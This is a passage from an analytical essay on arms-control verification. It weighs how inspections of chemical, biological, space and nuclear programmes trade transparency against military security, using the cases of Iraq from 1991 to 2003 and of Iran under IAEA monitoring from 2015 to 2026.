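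Some specialists are more optimistic. Gleason's *Charting a Path* (2024) questions whether verification in space is as difficult as American policymakers believe. The study calls verification a "surmountable obstacle", according to Breaking Defense's *Despite conventional wisdom, space arms control verification possible* (2024). States could also limit what they do instead of what they own, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies in the dead zone. A ban on destroying satellites in tests, for example, would not require anyone to look inside a spacecraft. But Secure World Foundation's *Verifying Compliance Constructs to Constrain Counterspace Capabilities* (2024) notes that only the United States has a worldwide system for detecting missile launches, so other countries would have trouble checking such a ban themselves. Even compliance with the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is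 still largely unverified. In May 2026 officials and experts met in Geneva to discuss how to check it, according to GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space*.

### Managed access to chemical plants

States began negotiating a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1980. Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted in 1987. Negotiators then had to decide how to check thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, provides for routine inspections of declared plants and challenge inspections elsewhere.

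Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX of the convention and its verification annex set out the procedure:

1. The accusing state sends its request to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate. The organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three-quarters of its members.
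2. The host receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its point of entry. The accusing state may ask to send an observer with them.
3. Within 36 hours of their arrival, the host takes the inspectors to the edge of the site. They can monitor vehicles leaving it while the two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see.
4. The host must let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. They may then stay for up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend the inspection.

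Once the inspectors are inside, the host can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. It may remove documents, cover equipment, switch off computers, or ask the inspectors to enter only a sample of buildings, which they choose. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way.

The host can also limit the chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances listed in the treaty. This works like an information barrier, since the inspectors can identify a banned nerve agent without learning the recipe for a new plastic. In the model, managed access lowers the rate $a$. It also lowers the chance of detection somewhat, because a violator has up to four and a half days to clean up before the inspectors enter.

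The chemical industry helped design these protections. It wanted to avoid intrusive inspections, but governments persuaded it to accept them. Vaynman and Volpe give two reasons why governments were able to do this. Chemical companies in many countries were already used to government inspectors, because their products could poison people and pollute the environment. And by the 1990s the industry's technology was mature and widespread, so foreign inspectors would find few secrets that would help a competitor.

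No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, even though the United States publicly accused Russia and Syria, among others, of violations. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating. Governments may also have been reluctant to make an accusation they might fail to prove, particularly against a host with four days to prepare. Managed access has made states willing to sign, but nobody has tried it in the kind of dispute that challenge inspections were designed for.

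The United States also had second thoughts about openness after signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 1998 law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which the convention does not permit. The law also forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

### Why there are no germ inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. The negotiators left them out because the Soviet Union would not have accepted on-site inspections. The United States did not insist on them because it saw little military value in biological weapons and had already decided to give up its own. It also assumed the Soviets had little reason to cheat, but they went on to build a large secret programme.

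In the theory's terms, this was a closed deal based on a mistaken estimate of the temptation to cheat. Vaynman and Volpe regard it as moderate support for their framework. They would expect no treaty in this case, but the weakness of the one that exists illustrates their reasons. They suggest that no treaty might have been better.

In the 1990s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a protocol that provided for declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The decisive moment in its failure came in July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft even with changes. Vaynman and Volpe date the failure to 2002. American officials gave several reasons for rejecting the draft, only some of which involve the transparency–security trade-off.

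Biodefence fits the theory best. A country's defensive research shows which diseases it can and can't detect and treat, which could help an enemy choose a weapon. But secrecy also protected the United States from embarrassment. In September 2001 American newspapers revealed that the government had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials described this as defensive research, while critics thought it came close to breaking the treaty. Inspectors might also have questioned whether it was legal.

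Biotechnology companies also strongly opposed inspections. Unlike chemical companies, they were working on new and valuable discoveries that a visitor might copy. But Britain, Germany and other European countries with large drug industries were willing to continue with the draft, so trade secrets alone cannot explain the American decision.

The Americans also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a violator could keep a tiny sample of a microbe and grow a large quantity when needed, using ordinary equipment. If that argument was right, the protocol would have failed even if inspections had revealed no secrets. The United States and its allies also had export controls on equipment that could make biological weapons, and they feared that other members would use the protocol to weaken those controls. The Bush administration was also sceptical of multilateral arms control in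 general. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, attributes the protocol's failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls.

The members set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen the convention, with verification on its agenda. According to Daley, the convention still had no standing verification regime as of August 2026.

### The same ratings, different outcomes

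Vaynman and Volpe rate chemicals and modern biotechnology identically. In both cases, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology has low integration in the armed forces and high integration in the economy. Yet they place chemicals with the technologies that states can inspect and biotechnology in the dead zone. They justify this by asking whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each case, which they judge from the negotiations.

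This is close to circular, because the framework is supposed to predict how the negotiations turned out. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that governments generally care more about military secrets than commercial ones. On that assumption, biotechnology belongs in the same category as chemicals, and the framework would have predicted inspectors for both.

The contrast between the two industries may depend more on how new and valuable the knowledge at a site is than on how widely people use the technology. The chemical industry's size and dangers had already brought in government inspectors, and its age meant that it had fewer secrets left to protect. These conditions made inspection easier, even though the industry supplies nearly every part of the economy, which should have made it harder.

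Biotechnology's commercial secrets also came too late to explain why the original treaty of 1972 had no inspectors, though they better explain the failure of 2001. Vaynman and Volpe date biotechnology's high civilian integration from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. By their own account, however, commercial interest grew rapidly only after 1973, when new techniques made genetic engineering practical, and the first genetically engineered drug won American approval in 1982. The negotiators of 1972 therefore had little biotechnology industry to protect.

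A high-or-low rating of distinguishability also leaves out differences in how much an inspection could prove. Chemical and biological technologies both rate low, but inspectors could expect to learn much more about compliance from a chemical sample. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so finding it in a factory is strong evidence of a violation. Finding anthrax in a laboratory is not strong evidence, because scientists need it to develop vaccines.

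Other ratings are debatable too. Vaynman and Volpe rate aircraft as easy to distinguish, although governments between the world wars rejected limits on them partly because airliners could become bombers. They give artillery the same rating, but they also describe how the German firm Rheinmetall disguised its gun-making as railway work after the First World War. The right rating depends on whether an agreement limits the weapon or its production, because a finished gun is easy to recognise but the machines that make it are not.

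Technologies that changed over time avoid some of these problems, because each can be compared with itself in an earlier period. Long-range rockets became easier to distinguish around 1970, and agreements followed. Space technology became harder to distinguish and more widely used at about the same time, and the anti-satellite talks failed. These opposite changes are the best evidence for the framework, but the dates do not fit it neatly. In 1972, two years after Vaynman and Volpe's dividing line, the superpowers agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty not to develop, test or deploy missile defences in space.

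## Iraq and the weapons inspectors, 1991 to 2003

In 1991 the United Nations Security Council sent inspectors to Iraq to look for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The United States invaded in 2003 to remove these weapons, but Iraq no longer had them. Coe and Vaynman blame the transparency–security trade-off. They argue that inspections thorough enough to prove that Iraq had disarmed would also have helped the United States overthrow Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. There is good evidence that Iraq's fear of this shaped its behaviour in the later 1990s. The fear explains much less about the years before 1995, and removing it might not have prevented the war.

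### The terms of the ceasefire

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. Security Council Resolution 687, passed in April 1991, set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify the chemical, biological and missile disarmament, and assigned the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

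The inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq without notice, the same "anytime, anywhere" access that American officials had decided was too dangerous to allow the Soviet Union. The victors could demand it because Iraq, like Germany in 1919, had lost a war. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2023), who has studied Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials, compares the resolution to the Treaty of Versailles.

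In return, the Council could lift the sanctions it had imposed over Kuwait, which were ruining the Iraqi economy, but the resolution did not make this automatic. The states that had just fought Iraq would decide whether it had done enough, and the United States could veto lifting the sanctions. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state rewards the other in every period for complying, whereas Iraq had to disarm first with no guarantee of a reward.

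### Concealment and a defection

Iraq's weapons scientists advised their government to declare everything, because programmes with thousands of employees were too large to hide. Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, overruled them and decided that Iraq would declare only what it thought outsiders already knew. Inspectors soon photographed a convoy of trucks carrying away equipment for a nuclear weapons programme. Iraq denied having such a programme, then admitted it within days.

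During 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed chemical and biological weapons that it should have handed over. Iraqi officials later said they had feared an attack if they revealed weapons nobody knew about. The destruction eliminated most of the weapons, but it left Iraq unable to prove that they were gone. UNSCOM wanted to account for every warhead, and nobody could establish how many there had been.

By 1992 UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. In October 1991 the CIA had concluded that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, not to avoid admitting past misdeeds. Braut-Hegghammer says this judgement was sensible at the time, but finds that nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq began to cooperate more.

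Early in 1995 UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence of a biological weapons programme. In July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. On 7 August Kamil fled to Jordan after a family quarrel and told inspectors about biological warheads and a crash programme before the Gulf War to build a nuclear bomb. Iraqi officials then filled a henhouse on Kamil's farm with documents and computer disks they had previously hidden, and hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

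Before Kamil defected, the inspectors had already forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents. Coe and Vaynman therefore give them too little credit when they write that only his chance defection exposed the concealed parts of Iraq's programmes, including most of its biological work. The inspectors had missed the warheads, but their success suggests that intrusive inspection could uncover even a programme that Iraq was determined to hide.

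According to *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of why threats succeed or fail, the CIA concluded in later reviews that the henhouse documents were a genuine attempt at full disclosure and that major concealment ended in 1995. At the time, however, the revelations convinced Western governments that Iraq was even better at lying than they had thought.

### From palace searches to war

UNSCOM then investigated how Iraq had hidden its weapons. Its inspectors went to military sites, presidential palaces and the offices of the security services, where Iraqi guards sometimes refused to let them in. American policy was hardening too. In March 1997 the secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to remove Saddam's government.

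Iraq stopped cooperating with the inspectors in August 1998. It relented briefly in November under threat of attack, but the inspectors left on 16 December, just before four days of American and British air strikes. Saddam had told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors".

The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), as Ritter (2000), a former UNSCOM inspector, recounts in *The Case for Iraq's Qualitative Disarmament*. Iraq kept the new inspectors out until November 2002, when the Council found it in breach of its obligations and the United States was threatening to invade. Iraq's leaders then told officials to let inspectors into sites even without Iraqi escorts. The inspectors began dismantling missiles that exceeded the permitted range by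 about 30 kilometres. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, thought Iraqi proposals could settle the remaining questions within months, but the United States invaded in March 2003.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. American troops later found nearly 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s, but Duelfer (2010), UNSCOM's former deputy head, wrote that none of Iraq's remaining stocks were "militarily significant".

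The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam had tried to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons while he worked to end the sanctions. The Americans may therefore have been right about his intentions, even though they were wrong about which weapons Iraq had. An agreement would have needed monitoring that continued long after the weapons were gone.

### The agency that hid the weapons and guarded Saddam

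Coe and Vaynman rely on an argument by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz about the Special Security Organization, which protected Saddam and watched the other intelligence services and the ruling Baath Party for signs of a coup. Saddam trusted this agency more than any other, so he also put it in charge of hiding weapons from the inspectors.

After 1995 the inspectors wanted proof that Iraq had stopped hiding its weapons work. To get it, they needed to visit the offices of the agency that guarded Saddam and question its staff, but those visits could also show an enemy how his guards worked and how to get past them. The palaces posed a similar problem. Saddam lived in them, but they were large and numerous enough to conceal serious weapons work, so the inspectors could not ignore them.

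The inspections were a real danger to Saddam because the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that they had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. Iraq had reason to be suspicious before then, because it could listen to the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls and read some of their faxes.

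American forces captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings when they occupied Iraq. In some, he and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime's internal security. These discussions are better evidence than a public complaint about spying, because the speakers were not trying to persuade foreigners. In another meeting, in 1998, Saddam told his colleagues that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw".

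Coe and Vaynman also point out that almost all the blocked visits involved palaces, the Special Security Organization or similar sites, and that the same places caused the most trouble in negotiations over access. But UNSCOM went to these places because it suspected the security services of hiding weapons, and Iraq would also have blocked visits there if the suspicion had been correct. Koblentz's explanation is more convincing because of the private recordings and the absence of weapons.

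The trade-off explains Iraq's behaviour mainly after 1995. In the first four years, ordinary cheating accounts for much of it. The trucks in 1991 were carrying nuclear equipment, although Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections "not because it had something to hide".

Iraq also differs from the earlier cases because Saddam worried about his own survival, whereas British ministers in 1933 worried about their country's defences. A coup could have removed him without making Iraq any weaker. For a dictator, inspections could be intolerable even if they revealed nothing useful to a foreign army. The model treats a state and its ruler as one player, so it can represent Saddam's fear only as a loss for Iraq as a whole.

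### Did Saddam want Iran to wonder?

A popular explanation after the 2003 war was that Saddam had disarmed but wanted Iran, which he had fought from 1980 to 1988, to think he might still have weapons. An Iraqi general called this supposed strategy "deterrence by doubt". UN inspectors had suggested something similar as early as 1992. The idea gained support after Saddam told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he feared an Iranian invasion.

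The Iraqi archives don't support the theory that Saddam pretended to have banned weapons to frighten Iran. Helfont (2023), a historian of Saddam's foreign policy, writes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that scholars have found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of records. The general who had claimed otherwise later withdrew his claim and said that Western news reports had influenced him. The theory also doesn't fit with Iraq having spent a decade telling the world that it had no banned weapons. Pauly found no new evidence for the theory either.

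Saddam might still have welcomed Iran's uncertainty without planning it, and he might not have said so in a recorded meeting. If he did keep inspectors away to preserve that uncertainty, the trade-off would still be part of the explanation, because inspection would have exposed his weakness to a third country, as British ministers feared it would expose theirs to France. Coe and Vaynman's model has no third country, but adding one would not change the reasoning much.

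### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) offers a more serious alternative explanation. Iraq had lied in 1991 and then had to decide how much to confess. Each new confession gave the Security Council another reason to distrust Iraq and keep the sanctions, but continued denial also kept them in place.

In 1995, Iraqi leaders argued over whether to admit to the biological weapons programme. The senior minister Tariq Aziz wanted to, since Iraq had admitted to nearly everything else. Kamil objected that the admission would contradict Iraq's earlier declarations on chemical weapons, which had helped to hide the biological work. He expected that the inspectors would then reopen every file and the sanctions would never end. The July declaration, a compromise between the two men, acknowledged large quantities of biological agents but claimed that Iraq had never put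 them in weapons, which was hard to believe.

Iraq was also hiding crimes. It had tested biological weapons on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. They may have refused to implicate the security services because they feared prosecution as well as coups. Koblentz's argument and the cheater's dilemma therefore overlap, and a blocked visit to a security office could be evidence for either.

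Even when Saddam decided to cooperate, his subordinates did not always obey. Braut-Hegghammer describes senior officials pleading for hours with staff who would not believe the order was genuine. Some employees hid valuable documents, including centrifuge designs, in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. In late 2002 officials told staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication, to avoid anything that might look like a violation. Precautions like this looked like a cover-up to outsiders. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons, citing intercepted orders to clean up sites before inspections. According to Helfont, the Iraqis had been worried about traces of a programme that had ended long before.

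Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out failures of this kind. It has no false alarms, and a state in the model that decides to open itself to inspection can do so, whereas Saddam could order openness and still not get it.

Iraqi documents from early 2002 provide an unusual test of the two explanations. The regime considered publishing its declarations about past weapons programmes in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials warned that publication might spread weapons knowledge in violation of Iraq's treaty obligations, or expose Iraq's foreign suppliers. They mentioned the need to keep military capabilities secret only for ballistic missiles, and Braut-Hegghammer does not consider it a central theme. The old declarations would have revealed little about Saddam's bodyguards, so the documents do not contradict Koblentz's account of the palaces. But they do show that protecting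 military secrets was only one of several reasons for Iraq's reticence.

### Would the United States have taken a deal?

Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam's regime, he could have accepted as many as Washington wanted, the inspections would have confirmed that Iraq was complying, and there would have been no war. If the inspectors could have reported banned weapons and nothing else, Iraq would have lost an important reason to block them after 1995. But to avoid war, the inspectors would still have had to convince Washington that Iraq was complying, and Washington would have had to prefer a disarmed Iraq under Saddam to an Iraq without him.

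Convincing Washington that Iraq had disarmed would have been hard, because inspectors could not find weapons that Iraq had destroyed in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have watched every possible site, and that the Iraq Survey Group settled the question at modest cost despite an insurgency. But the Survey Group worked under a military occupation, with captured archives and with former officials in custody, so its success is weak evidence of what inspectors could have achieved while Saddam was in power.

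Inspectors could stop Iraq from rearming without resolving every question about 1991. Two months before the war, MERIP's *A Case for Concern, Not a Case for War* (2003) argued that inspections had already done this through long-term monitoring of sites and controls on imports. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, expected renewed inspections to provide high confidence in Iraq's disarmament, but acknowledged that they might provide less certainty than an occupation and would not change the regime.

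It is less clear whether American leaders would have accepted that result. Pauly argues that the main obstacle was their inability to promise an end to the punishment. Lee Feinstein, a former State Department official, recalled that Congress would have "leapt down our throats" if the administration had greatly loosened sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, also thought lifting them was politically impossible in the United States.

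Iraq had no assurance that the sanctions would end, which is a different commitment problem from the one in Coe and Vaynman's model, where the United States cannot promise not to exploit what inspectors learn. Inspectors who revealed no secrets would have solved only the problem in the model. Pauly accepts that inspections also threatened Saddam's rule, but finds the threat to his rule strongest as an explanation after 1998, when removing him had become open American policy.

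An agreement became even less likely under President George W. Bush. Bush said in an April 2002 interview that he had made up his mind "that Saddam needs to go". In July, his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, told a State Department official who wanted to discuss Iraq that the president had already decided. In March 2003, Bush said privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left the country.

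Historians still disagree about why Bush wanted this. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides them into two schools. The security school holds that the administration mainly feared Iraq's weapons and its links to terrorists. Debs and Monteiro argue similarly, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that the main American motive was to stop a suspected nuclear weapons programme. If they are right, convincing proof of disarmament could have mattered a great deal.

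The hegemony school holds that the United States invaded Iraq to preserve and extend its dominance, which included spreading liberal values. If Bush wanted to demonstrate American power by defeating Saddam, no inspection agreement could have done that. The model would not apply, because it assumes that conflict always leaves the two sides with less to divide than a deal would, and a government that values victory itself may not see it that way.

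Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States imposed sanctions, encouraged rebellion and finally invaded largely to end Iraq's pursuit of banned weapons. On this view, American hostility resulted partly from failed inspections and would have faded if they had succeeded. But the United States was already planning for a coup in early 1992, long before the disputes over palaces. Albright also said in her 1997 speech that Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful", which suggests that the hostility no longer depended on the inspections.

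The last months before the war also fit the counterfactual poorly. Iraq gave inspectors more access than before, although its leaders had never had more reason to fear an American attack, and the United States invaded anyway. Coe and Vaynman could fairly say that this cooperation came too late, after four years without inspectors, but by then Iraqi resistance to inspection was no longer the main obstacle to peace.

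The counterfactual is more plausible for 1998 than for 2003. If inspectors had been able to stay without endangering Saddam, American intelligence agencies would have had four more years of reports from inside Iraq. Instead, as Coe and Vaynman note, the agencies' 2002 conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons rested almost entirely on presumption. Some analysts would probably have dismissed reports of no weapons as another deception. Bush might have gone to war regardless, but he would have found it much harder to persuade Congress and the British government that hidden weapons were the reason.

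## Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2015 to 2026

Iran is the nearest thing to a test of the idea that a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. The IAEA has inspected Iranian nuclear sites under an agreement in force since 1974, and in 2015 Iran gave it far more access than that agreement required. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the main plants its inspectors had been visiting, and Iran has kept the inspectors out of those plants since. There is little evidence that the agency leaked secrets to the attackers, but even neutral inspectors who learn where a country keeps its uranium also learn where an attacker could bomb it.

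### The access Iran allowed

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235, to around 5 per cent for most power stations and about 90 per cent for a bomb. The same centrifuges can produce either, so inspectors needed to know how many Iran had and how it was using them.

The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors regular access to Iran's enrichment plants and continuous surveillance of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. Iran also had to buy nuclear components through a dedicated channel that the other parties could monitor. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began provisionally applying the Additional Protocol in January 2016. This agreement gives inspectors broader access to information and places.

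Inspectors had less access to military sites. Coe and Vaynman write that the deal included no monitoring of bases such as those where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, an essential step towards a nuclear weapon. They think that monitoring nuclear plants but not these bases helped make the deal possible. Inspectors in a centrifuge plant would learn little of military value beyond the nuclear programme, whereas easy access to a base could show the United States what to hit in a future war. On this view, critics who wanted inspectors to have access to every site were asking for a deal that Iran could not safely have signed.

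Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious site anywhere in Iran, including on a military base, but Iran could dispute the request, and settling the dispute could take 24 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the host of a challenge inspection less than a fifth of that time. Tobey (2015), in *The Iranian Nuclear-Inspection Charade*, criticised the Iran deal's "delayed, managed access" and argued that Iran should have had to submit a complete declaration of its nuclear work. Twenty-four days is probably too short to remove every trace of uranium from a building, but it may be long enough to clear away an explosives experiment that used no uranium. The delay therefore protected work on the weapon itself more than it protected secret enrichment.

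The division between plants and bases fits the theory, but it doesn't show that Iran was protecting military secrets unrelated to nuclear weapons. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). A government hiding evidence of that programme would also have kept inspectors away from its explosives sites.

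### How inspection could help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman cite the political scientist Austin Long on the danger that inspectors would reveal targets on military bases. But Long's article, *If you really want to bomb Iran, take the deal* (Good Authority, 2015), discusses the enrichment plants and the workshops that supplied them, and does not mention military bases. Coe and Vaynman regard those plants and workshops as the safe part of the deal.

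Long had spent much of the previous decade assessing military options against Iran. He argued to Americans who feared that a deal would rule out bombing that it would make bombing more effective. One of the main objections to an attack was that Iran would soon rebuild, because the United States knew too little about how Iran made centrifuges. Inspectors watching the workshops and the purchasing channel would give American intelligence an "unparalleled opportunity" to list them as targets. Inspections would help even when Iran obstructed them, because its evasions would show intelligence agencies where to look.

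There was a precedent in Iraq. The United States used data from UN inspectors to choose targets for its air strikes there in 1998, according to The Intercept (2015).

Some of the advantages Long described had nothing to do with information. The deal concentrated most of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz, which American bombs could destroy more easily than the deeply buried plant at Fordow. It also cut Iran's stock of enriched uranium, so Iran would need longer to make a bomb with whatever survived an attack. Other countries would be more likely to support an attack if Iran had broken an agreement first. A country that accepted the same limits without inspectors would still give its enemy most of these advantages. Coe and Vaynman's model does not include them, because the state in it promises only not to build new weapons and gives up nothing it already has.

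Long's argument also makes it harder to distinguish plants that are safe to open to inspectors from bases that are not. A centrifuge plant may reveal little about the rest of a country's armed forces, but Iran's plants were the sites the United States was most likely to bomb. Their location, layout and contents were both evidence of compliance and targeting information.

### From full access to almost none

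The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, who still visited the enrichment plants. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, later warned of "considerable challenges" in confirming how many centrifuges Iran had, according to Crisis Group.

Meanwhile Iran was enriching uranium far beyond the deal's limit of 3.67 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. Grossi has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to build them.

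On 12 June 2025 the agency's board of 35 governments found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Enrichment plants, centrifuge workshops and, on request, other sites |
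| February 2021 to June 2025 | Declared nuclear sites, but not centrifuge workshops |
| June to August 2025 | Nothing until late August, then the Bushehr power station |
| September 2025 to February 2026 | Undamaged sites only |
| From March 2026 | Bushehr only, on occasional visits |

Inspectors regained some access after September 2025, when Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November. On 20 November the board passed a resolution demanding fuller information, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day.

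Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)), but it did not bring inspectors back to the bombed plants.

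In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency had no inspectors in the country and that the supreme leader had not authorised talks (PressTV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026).

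### What is documented and what is alleged

Some Iranian complaints about the agency are not about leaks. The former foreign minister Javad Zarif accused Grossi of complicity because Israel had used his critical report of May 2025 as a pretext for its attack. Grossi replied that it was "absolutely absurd" to call a report a green light for an attack (The National (2025)). Even if Zarif was right, the report had not revealed a secret, and inspectors are supposed to report suspected violations.

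The allegation of leaking predates the attack. In June 2025, according to TASS, Iran's Fars news agency quoted an unnamed Iranian intelligence source as saying that secret Israeli documents showed the IAEA passing Iran's confidential letters to Israel. The source said the IAEA had also given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. An Iranian outlet published some of the documents, but according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025), they did not appear to contain concrete evidence.

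An Israeli newspaper is not a neutral source on whether the agency passed on Iranian secrets, but Iran's official letters also give reason to doubt it. Eslami wrote to Grossi four times between 13 and 22 June, and the agency circulated the letters at Iran's request in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). He accused Grossi of negligence, inaction and complicity, but he did not say that the agency had given anyone Iranian secrets. It would be strange to leave this out if Iran had good proof of it.

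A smaller incident is well documented. After inspecting Fordow on 14 May 2025, two inspectors took some pages describing the inside of the plant to Vienna instead of leaving them at the agency's office at the site. The agency admitted the mistake and returned the pages on 26 May. It maintains that nothing in them compromised the plant's security and that nobody breached confidentiality. Iran disagreed and barred both inspectors. The pages left Fordow less than six weeks before American aircraft bombed it, but there is no public evidence that anyone outside the agency saw them.

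In June 2025 Grossi said the agency had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed confidential agency documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). This was misconduct by Iran, but it makes Iranian fears of a leak more reasonable, because if Iran could obtain the agency's documents, Israel or the United States might have done so too.

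In November 2025, Grossi called the accusation of helping Israel "lies" and said that the bombed sites and much of what happened inside them were publicly known (The Jerusalem Post (2025)). That is a fair answer to the charge of leaking, but inspection may still have helped the attackers, because the agency's reports were one reason the public knew so much.

### What the attackers needed to know

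Much of what the attackers did required intelligence that nuclear inspectors could not have supplied. In June 2025 Israel killed senior commanders as well as scientists. The strikes of February 2026 hit command centres, air defences, missile launch sites and military airfields, none of which the IAEA inspects. Israel also had excellent intelligence of its own. In 2018 its spies stole Iran's nuclear archive, which then became an important source for the IAEA.

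The Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant comes close to a natural experiment. Iran told the agency about the new plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the attacks began. They had to cancel, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Yet in February 2026 Iran told the agency that the plant had been attacked. If so, the attackers hit a site whose location they could not have learned from inspectors. But they may have hit it by chance while bombing other buildings at Isfahan, and nobody has verified Iran's statement.

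The centrifuge workshops are better evidence for Long's argument. During the June 2025 war, the agency announced that two had been hit, at Karaj and in Tehran, and that it had monitored both under the 2015 deal. Israel may have found them without the agency's help. But when Iran closed the workshops to inspectors in 2021, it could not remove what they had recorded. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that expels inspectors becomes as hard to attack as it was before they came. Real workshops are difficult to move, so a state that opens them to inspectors may stay exposed for years after inspections end.

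The timing suggests that inspection data did not prompt the decision to attack. Inspectors saw the most between 2016 and early 2021, and the United States left the deal during that period without bombing Iran. The attack came when the agency knew less and Iran had a much larger stock of highly enriched uranium. National intelligence was probably enough for most of the operation. Years of inspection may have added detail about the known plants, but the public evidence does not show how much.

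### The case for a neutral inspector, and its limits

A neutral inspector makes some agreements easier. The 2015 deal let Iran insist on inspectors from countries it had diplomatic relations with, which excluded Americans. Iran could also reject individual inspectors, as it did after the incident at Fordow. It would very likely have refused American officials the access it gave the IAEA. Other governments had reason to trust the agency's findings more than Iran's assurances or American accusations.

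The agency reports much more than whether a state is complying. In November 2025 its board, which includes the United States, asked for the "locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. In February 2026, according to ThePrint, the agency confirmed for the first time that Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Diplomats had already said this, but this was an official report to governments, one of which attacked Iran again later that month.

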